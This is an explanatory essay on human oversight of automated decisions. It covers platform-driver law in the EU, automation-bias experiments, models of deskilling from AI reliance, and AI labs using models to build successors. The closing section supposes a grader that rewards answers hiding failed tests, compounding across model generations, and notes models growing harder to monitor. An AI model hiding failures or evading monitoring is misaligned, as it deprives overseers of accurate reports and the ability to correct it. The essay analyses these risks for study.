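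A new case would extend Article 22 from dismissal to pay. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. WIE International's summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that every automated pay offer and trip allocation is an unlawful automated decision. Consultants working for the foundation estimate that 66.7 per cent of the British drivers in their data lost income, on average £5,337 a year, and that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers did, on average €7,508 a year. These estimates are preliminary, and the averages cover only the drivers who lost income.

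Uber handles far too many trips to put a person in charge of each offer. If the drivers win, it would have to persuade the court that one of the exceptions applies, or return to something like a fixed formula, where people choose the rule and anyone can check the result.

### What the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act add

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do anything equally harmful. This rule, in Article 10, isn't limited to solely automated decisions. Platforms must also have enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. That protection is sensible, because a reviewer who often reinstates drivers makes work for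 her employer and may be seen as troublesome.

Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, they must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, which may mean changing the system or ending its use.

Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their decision systems and the weight of each, including how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. They must do so by the first working day, and again before any change that affects working conditions. A driver could then find out, rather than guess, whether refusing two trips affects the next one offered.

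Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that software takes "or supports", which closes the gap Metikoš identified. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension, dismissal or refusal to pay by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Two weeks is quick for a legal procedure, but a suspended worker may have no income during that time.

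The directive still doesn't require a person to set pay or assign trips. Article 11 also doesn't cover "business users", a category in EU law that includes self-employed people who sell to consumers through a platform. Whether a driver gets the review may therefore depend on whether she counts as an employee. Another part of the directive should help, because it presumes employment where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

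Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The high-risk category includes AI that assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour, monitors their performance or helps to decide on dismissals. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore remains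 the main protection for most European drivers.

Article 14 also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias. Experiments suggest that a warning will not do much.

### How well people check a machine

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. The aid made its users worse at noticing events it failed to point out, even though the gauges showed them. They responded correctly to these events 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges.

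Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

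A hiring experiment comes closer to the decisions that platforms make. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases, so the biased advice must have produced the preference.

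Machine advice can also change what people are trying to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to decide either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to grant government home-improvement loans. Some saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, which improved their predictions but also made them give risk more weight relative to other considerations. This shift reduced the aid granted in the loans task by 8.3 per cent and widened the racial gap in detention in the release task by 1.9 per cent. A platform's reviewer who sees a fraud score first may likewise start to treat avoiding fraud as their only goal.

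These participants were not professionals, and nobody's freedom or home was at stake. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) partly addressed these limitations with an experiment on about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, the kind of people whom the law expects to act as overseers. They made simulated hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, and were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

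The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from studies of real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff, who didn't know about the fault, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a later study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that the gap between the rates at which black and white children were investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the algorithm alone had decided, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions.

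Unlike most experimental subjects, the hotline staff had information from outside the software. They had talked to the caller and could read the family's case records. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a related pattern when they combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, but the combination tended to help where the people were better than the AI on their own.

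The Amsterdam court's interest in interviews therefore seems wise. A reviewer in Kraków who reads only the software's report has no more information than the software had. If she calls the driver, she may learn that the "unnecessary detour" was needed because a bridge was closed.

A second reviewer is a poor substitute for that call. Suppose 100 drivers are falsely accused of fraud and each reviewer spots 20 per cent of the errors, as the least experienced radiologists did. With one reviewer, 80 drivers are wrongly dismissed. If two reviewers must agree on each dismissal, and they err independently, 64 are still dismissed. But they won't err independently if both read the same report, so the number would be closer to 80.

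### Oversight as an excuse

Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight that most of them require. The policies may then do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that nobody should be using. It also lets the agency or company blame a reviewer who confirms a false accusation, even if she had only forty seconds per case.

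In 2021, Uber won its first court case by describing its review team. The drivers had to appeal to find out how little Uber could say about what the team had done. A similar problem arose in Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The government later scrapped the system.

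In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes work on human oversight for concentrating on the person operating the system and giving too little attention to whether the person affected by a decision can understand and question it. A driver, for example, may care less about the reviewer's state of mind than about getting someone to listen to her.

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures have known causes and can be addressed by, for example, giving reviewers more than forty seconds and protecting those who fear their managers. The directive provides some of this. Its evaluations, required every two years, also resemble Green's own recommendation that institutions justify an algorithm and show that the planned oversight works before they use it. However, under the directive the platform evaluates itself, after the system is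 already running.

The reply would be stronger if platforms had to publish how often reviewers overrule the software. A low rate would prove little by itself, since the software might usually be right. But in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. People with a grievance may have been more willing to respond. Still, if close to half of a platform's deactivations were mistaken, reviewers who overruled 1 per cent of them would be missing nearly all the mistakes.

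Planted cases would better measure how often reviewers catch errors. Airports already test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. A platform could similarly add invented drivers with false fraud reports to the review queue. If reviewers clear 10 out of 50 such drivers, they catch about 20 per cent of errors of that kind, which is a poor rate however well they were trained. The directive doesn't require such a test, but it doesn't stop a regulator or a union from asking for one.

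A human decision also takes longer, which is a real drawback when a passenger reports that a driver is drunk. The platform would need someone on duty at night with the authority to suspend the driver at once, which seems reasonable to expect of a company of Uber's size. Requiring a person to decide makes sense for suspensions and dismissals, which are fairly rare and can ruin someone. It makes much less sense for pay, where a published formula and the power to bargain over it would help drivers more than a reviewer could.

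### Who holds the five rights

| Decision right | Pay and trip offers | Suspension and dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The platform | The platform |
| Take the single decision | Software makes the offer; the driver accepts or refuses | Software in the cases behind the Dutch fine; a person under the directive |
| Override or halt | The platform | The platform's reviewers, if they have the time and authority |
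| Change or retire | The platform, which must consult workers' representatives under the directive; courts and regulators can order changes | The same |
| Contest or leave | Explanation and review under the directive; drivers can log off | Written reasons and a review within two weeks under the directive; courts under Article 22 |

Most entries that mention the directive describe rights that workers in 24 countries did not yet have at the start of December 2026. The right to refuse an offer is also weaker than it looks if drivers believe refusing will count against them.

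A driver who leaves a platform loses the benefit of her ratings as well as the trips. The ratings are tied to her account, so even after five years of good ones she starts on another platform without a reputation. This is a mild form of entrenchment, since the longer she works for a platform, the more she loses by leaving. The directive gives her the right to take her ratings and reviews with her, but it doesn't require the next platform to give them any weight.

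## Reliance on AI assistants and the loss of skill

Someone who stops using an AI assistant may find that she can no longer do the work, whereas drivers who leave a platform lose their ratings but can still drive. She begins by delegating the tasks that the AI does better than she does. She then gets less practice, so her skill declines, the AI's advantage grows, and she delegates more. Whether this positive feedback traps her depends on how fast the skill fades, how quickly she changes her habits and how good the AI is.

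### A model with two outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe the loop with two equations:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θ is a person's skill at one kind of task when she works alone, from 0 to 1, and θₐ is the AI's skill on the same scale. The share of those tasks that she gives to the AI is p. The left-hand sides are the rates at which θ and p change over time, t. The decay rate, Δ, is how fast unused skill fades compared with how fast practice builds it, and κ is how quickly she changes her reliance when one way of working gives better results.

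In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the gain from practice, which is larger when she does more of the work herself and has more left to learn. Δpθ is the loss from disuse. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is her average error when she works alone and (1 − θₐ)² is the AI's, so delegation grows whenever the AI's error is smaller than hers. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

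If an employer fixes the share of work delegated, p, at 30 per cent, skill settles where practice and decay balance, at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). When Δ is 2, skill settles at 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.54. Novices and experts both reach this level, provided they start with some skill.

If people adjust how much they delegate based on the results, no such compromise lasts. The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Which one a person reaches depends on which side of a boundary their skill and delegation start. The boundary passes through a saddle point, where skill and delegation are in balance but almost any small disturbance grows. At this point, the person's skill equals the AI's skill, θₐ, and delegation equals (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ), where Δ is the decay rate. If θₐ is 0.5 and Δ is 2, the saddle point is at skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3.

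The table shows results for two people, Anna and Ben, who both start with skill 0.4. At first, Anna delegates 20 per cent of her tasks and Ben delegates 30 per cent. The AI's skill is 0.5, the decay rate is 2 and the speed is 3. Time is in arbitrary units, and the error is averaged over all tasks, including those the AI does.

| Time | Anna's skill | Anna's delegation | Anna's error | Ben's skill | Ben's delegation | Ben's error |
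|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

Anna and Ben both improve at first and both delegate more, so who will keep the skill can't be predicted from their early progress. Anna overtakes the AI just after time 2 and then has a reason to delegate less. Ben's delegation grows too fast for him to overtake it, and his skill peaks at about 0.43 and then falls. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary between keeping and losing the skill is at about 24 per cent delegation.

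Ben's error column shows that his finished work is never worse than when he started, even as his own skill falls by more than half. This is worrying because a manager who checked only the finished work would see no reason to step in.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill lowers the boundary, which enlarges the region that leads to low skill. Anyone who delegates at least a little and has less than perfect skill would fall into that region if the AI were skilled enough. At an AI skill of 0.8, the saddle's delegation level falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and Anna, who keeps her skill when the AI's is 0.5, would lose it.

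They also prove that the AI's advantage is temporary for someone who starts below its level. It ends no later than when that person would have reached the AI's level by practising alone. Starting from a skill of 0.4, reaching that level alone takes about 0.7 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5, and 5.1 if it is 0.8. A better AI can therefore appear worth using for much longer.

This comparison depends on the model's generous assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect. If people level off below the AI's standard, delegation can permanently improve their work, and any argument for keeping the skill has to be based on something other than performance.

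### Can people relearn a lost skill?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a gloomier conclusion from a similar model. The title refers to a result in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In their model, skill H changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of tasks delegated, α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, allows for some relearning from nothing. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person, and also when other people delegate.

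In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.8 when the AI's capability was below 0.8. It fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90. Park and colleagues call the sharp drop around 0.85 a critical threshold, but concede that the threshold is a hypothesis from the model and that no one has observed it.

Their claim that lost skill is practically impossible to relearn comes from the factor H + ε, which makes learning depend on existing skill, on the grounds that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. If ε were zero, a person with no skill could never learn anything, even after the AI had gone. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.05, solving their equation shows that climbing from zero to half of full skill takes about 92 time units. They estimate about 2,000, and write of societies needing "centuries" to recover, but that estimate doesn't account for learning speeding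 up as skill returns. If learning didn't depend on existing skill, the same climb would take 14 time units.

Huang and Vishnoi's equation includes the same assumption, that learning requires skill, through its factor θ. They chose this factor to keep skill within bounds and don't present it as a fact about human learning. Removing θ(1 − θ) from their first equation would leave both stable outcomes and the saddle where they are. The split between Anna and Ben therefore comes from letting reliance follow results and doesn't depend on the assumption about learning, although very slow recovery does.

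The assumption that lost skills are hard to regain is doubtful for one person, since people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. It is more plausible for a hospital where everyone who trained without AI has retired, because nobody is left to teach the others.

### Doctors before and after AI

In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the clinics had the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

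Before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Lost skill is one explanation, but the clinics also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Hurried doctors may miss more, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Detection on the days with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the original figure. Either the AI only partly made up for lost skill, or something else had lowered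 detection on all days. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

These figures also show how reliance could make a tool look better than it is. A clinic that compared its days with and without AI in early 2022 would credit the AI with raising detection by 2.9 percentage points. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the months before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance also weakened the unaided group in some earlier trials, inflating the apparent benefit of AI. A police force that tests a new forecast on records shaped by the old one has much the same problem.

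*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial produced evidence against deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

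| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group's unaided detection changed significantly from the first period to the last. Ordinary learning over more than a year could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. The experienced doctors may have had little reason to rely on an AI that didn't help them.

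The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention on days without AI rather than losing the ability to spot polyps. That would still harm patients but be much easier to reverse.

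### Students and programmers

Experiments on learning give clearer results because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Students with a standard GPT-4 chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in the practice sessions than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. These students scored higher still in the practice sessions, and about the same in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

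In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who could not. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster.

Both experiments were short, and they show people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Neither tests the central prediction of Huang and Vishnoi's model, that a small difference in early reliance grows into a large difference in skill. They do show that the design of the tool matters, since the students with hints were also using GPT-4.

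### Judgements that people hand over

People also use assistants to decide what to believe and how to treat one another. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors worked. To protect users' privacy, they used software to rate the conversations.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone did next, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs. It has value judgement distortion potential if she leaves a moral judgement to the AI, and action distortion potential if she leaves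 it a decision or action in which her values are at stake.

Reality distortion potential was the most common severe form of disempowerment potential, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which makes harm more likely. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. Some people asked the AI for romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and appeared to send them almost unchanged. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

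These rates are low, but with hundreds of millions of people using assistants, they could still represent many cases. They don't directly measure skill, because the researchers saw single conversations and couldn't follow a person over months. A user who asks for a script may be able to write one herself.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Developers often use human feedback to train a preference model, software that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. This could create a second feedback loop, in which users approve of answers that replace their own judgement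 and training makes such answers more common. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing a skill isn't always a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS, and so can still go where they want. They would count deskilling as disempowerment only if the person needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

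Delegation also frees time for learning something else. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. Total skill rose modestly when people put all the time they saved into a task that the AI did badly. Once the AI became good at both tasks, the benefit disappeared and both skills collapsed. An AI that can do only part of a job therefore leaves its user another skill to develop, at least for a while.

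A school or hospital can't use the models to work out how much delegation is safe. Huang and Vishnoi present theirs as a qualitative account, and the data in their example calibration are invented. Park and colleagues fitted a forgetting rate to a single published result in each of four fields, which can't test the model because some rate will fit any single result. One of these results was the 17 per cent gap in the Turkish exam, although those students had learned less rather than forgotten more. Their model also closely fits mathematics scores from 15 countries over two decades, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. But schools changed in many other ways over that period, and the fit doesn't show that a threshold exists.

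People can also learn from AI tools. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. Huang and Vishnoi extend their model so that people learn from the AI's work at a rate β. Skill under full delegation then settles at βθₐ/(β + Δ) instead of zero. If the AI's skill θₐ is 0.8 and the learning rate β equals the decay rate Δ, the user's skill settles at 0.4. A user who learns very quickly from the AI could come close to its skill level, but she would need independent practice to exceed it.

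The most important skill to protect is probably the ability to tell when the AI is wrong. People with the right to override an AI can't use that right well if they have lost the knowledge needed to spot errors, and automation bias already makes checking difficult for experts. This is true even if the AI is better than any human on average, because the concern is control rather than performance. For this purpose, people need to keep much less than the full skill, since they can often recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one.

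### Practice, friction and tests without AI

Airlines have long dealt with a version of this problem. Park and colleagues cite research in which pilots largely kept their hand-flying skills but got worse at the mental tasks that automation had taken over. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has recommended since 2013 that pilots regularly fly by hand when conditions allow.

Scheduled practice may need to take up a lot of time. In Park and colleagues' simulations with an AI capability of 0.9, doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but 0.31 is still less than a third of full skill. Final skill passed 0.5 only when people did 40 per cent of their tasks without AI.

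The results from the Polish clinics suggest that this remedy may not be enough. After the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection fell. If the cause was lost skill, unaided work alone didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors rarely find out what they missed, whereas people in Huang and Vishnoi's model learn from feedback on their errors. A clinic could run the AI on a recording after an unaided examination and show the doctor any polyps she missed.

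People can also change their reliance more slowly. In the example, cutting the speed κ from 3 to 1 raises the boundary at skill 0.4 from about 24 to 29 per cent delegation, which is almost enough to save Ben. An even slower change would save him, because if he kept delegating 30 per cent, his skill would rise to 0.54 and overtake the AI's. But slower change hurts someone who is already better than the AI and relies on it heavily, because it delays her return to unaided work. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that people cut their reliance faster whenever they outperform the AI, but this wouldn't help Ben because he never outperforms it.

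Another option is to make delegation slightly inconvenient, for example by requiring users to attempt the task before the assistant answers. Huang and Vishnoi model this inconvenience as a penalty added to the AI's error. A penalty of 0.21 raises the total for an AI with skill 0.8 from 0.04 to 0.25, which makes it only as tempting as an AI with skill 0.5 and moves the boundary back up. But the penalty applies to everyone, including people who have good reason to delegate.

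These remedies are hard to adjust without knowing how people perform without AI. Huang and Vishnoi recommend having people do randomly chosen tasks unaided, because those who choose for themselves may pick the easy ones. Such tests could also test their model. If early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started equally skilled, the loop they describe would not matter in practice.

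### Who can still say no

Users choose which tasks to give an assistant, but its developer sets much of its goal by choosing which answers to reward in training. In a clinic, management decides what the AI is for.

The user normally makes the individual decision, both when she delegates a task and when she accepts the result. Someone who sends a scripted message without reading it has given up most of that decision, though nobody forced her to. The Polish doctors had less choice about using the AI, because the date determined whether it was on, but they still carried out the examination.

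A user can override the assistant by rejecting its answer, and a doctor can ignore a mark the software puts on the screen. Only the developer can turn off an online assistant for everyone. The developer also has the right to change or retire the model. An employer or clinic can change its own rules or stop using the product.

The user can contest an answer by arguing with the assistant or giving it a thumbs-down, and can leave by closing the program. Other people affected have fewer options. For example, a patient whose doctor has become less observant may never learn that there was anything to contest.

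The loss of skill can make an AI system hard to remove even when people keep all of these rights. A clinic can switch off its polyp detector in a moment, but if its doctors have come to depend on it, patients will get worse care until the doctors retrain. The longer the clinic waits, the fewer doctors it will have who ever worked without the detector.

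## AI systems that help to build their successors

AI companies have come to depend on AI much as the clinics have, and they use it to build more AI. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the new code, plans and runs some of the experiments, and helps to test the models that will replace it. This is a feedback loop, because a better model can do more of the work on the next one. If people no longer took part, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that this has not been achieved and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

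### What models do and what people still decide

| Step | Work that models do | Decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest ideas and next steps | Which research to pursue and how much computing power it gets |
| Writing code | Write and revise most of it | What to ask for and whether to accept it |
| Running experiments | Plan them, run them and interpret the results | Which results to trust and build on |
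| Training | Score many of the new model's answers | What the scores should reward |
| Testing | Look for failures and monitor behaviour | Whether to use or release the model |

Training is the part of the process that people see least. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can grade a mathematics problem by checking the answer. For an essay or a piece of advice, the grader is often another model following written instructions. People write the instructions and read a sample of the results, but they can't read millions of attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement, gives this as one reason for strict controls on research models.

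People set the objectives in training and give approval when a company decides on a release. Engineers used to approve code in detail, but they are now becoming supervisors.

### How much of the work AI does

Code is the easiest part of this work to count. The Decoder reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's production codebase, and engineers shipped on average eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

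The eightfold figure doesn't mean that Anthropic's research is eight times as fast. According to Tom's Hardware, the company calls lines of code a poor proxy for output and thinks the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. When code takes less effort to write, people ask for more of it, including code that wasn't worth writing before. In a LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, one commenter described testing more product ideas than before without finding good ones any more often.

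A second measure is meant to show who is in charge of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Errors in these ratings of Claude's contribution would distort the total, and outsiders can't redo them without the company's internal records. The rise is so steep that it probably reflects a real change, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentage.

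Forecasts that extend the trend are even less reliable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027. Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August reaches 51 per cent in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches 92 per cent.

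Anthropic has also compared models' research judgement with people's, and the models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64 per cent of the time. But Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic had picked the 129 moments in the study because the human's choice left room for improvement. Choosing a next step is also only part of research judgement, which includes knowing which problems are worth working on.

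METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

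These estimates become less precise as the tasks get longer. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's older set had few very long tasks, and that staff had often guessed how long people would need for them. One model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newer tasks were meant to help reduce this uncertainty. A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half the tasks of that length, and outside a test somebody has to find out which ones it failed.

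Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR had them design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a new research direction is another task where success is hard to check, so fast progress in coding may not carry over to it.

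### What could slow the loop

Even very fast AI might speed up research only modestly if people or computer chips remain the slowest part. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If coding is half of the work, making it eight times as fast makes the whole about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed. If AI can speed up 90 per cent of the work, the limit rises to 10 times the original speed.

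The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. Computing power is another limit, since an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week needs them whether a person or an AI designed it.

The best evidence that these limits haven't yet stopped the acceleration comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises. Capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

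Readers can't fully weigh that finding because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions cover most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. A doubled pace is equally consistent with a hard limit just ahead, as the coding example shows, and with no limit.

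Better judgement could make scarce computing power go further, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. This weakens the argument that limited chip supply will slow progress, but doesn't remove it. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, as Tom's Hardware describes it, computing power almost alone sets the pace of development, and people are pushed towards oversight and verification.

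People control the loop at the same steps where they slow it down. An engineer who takes an hour to review a change delays the loop by an hour, but the review also lets her reject the change. A company under pressure to move faster will see that delay as a drawback.

### How control could become entrenched

Suppose an engineer in 2024 needed an hour to review a colleague's code for the day. If the colleague now produces eight times as much code, reviewing it at the same pace takes a full working day. Reviewers therefore need AI to summarise the changes and pick out the risky ones. This may well catch bugs that a tired person would miss. But the reviewer then sees only what the AI passes on, and if similar models wrote the code and the summary, they may overlook the same bugs.

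A flaw in one model can also affect the next. Suppose a grader slightly favours answers that hide a failed test. The model it trains will hide failures more often, and if that model becomes the next grader, it may favour such answers more strongly. Whether the flaw grows depends on the gain, as with the microphone and loudspeaker. In an invented example, the number of hidden failures would double each generation without human checks. If checks remove 40 per cent of them, the number is multiplied by 1.2 each generation. If checks remove 60 per cent, it is multiplied by 0.8. Checks can therefore be useful without being perfect, but a small decline in their quality could matter a great deal.

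According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has warned that misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intended), which is now occasional, could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. The effects of a bad grader would persist after its removal, because the models it had already trained would remain unchanged. Researchers also report that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

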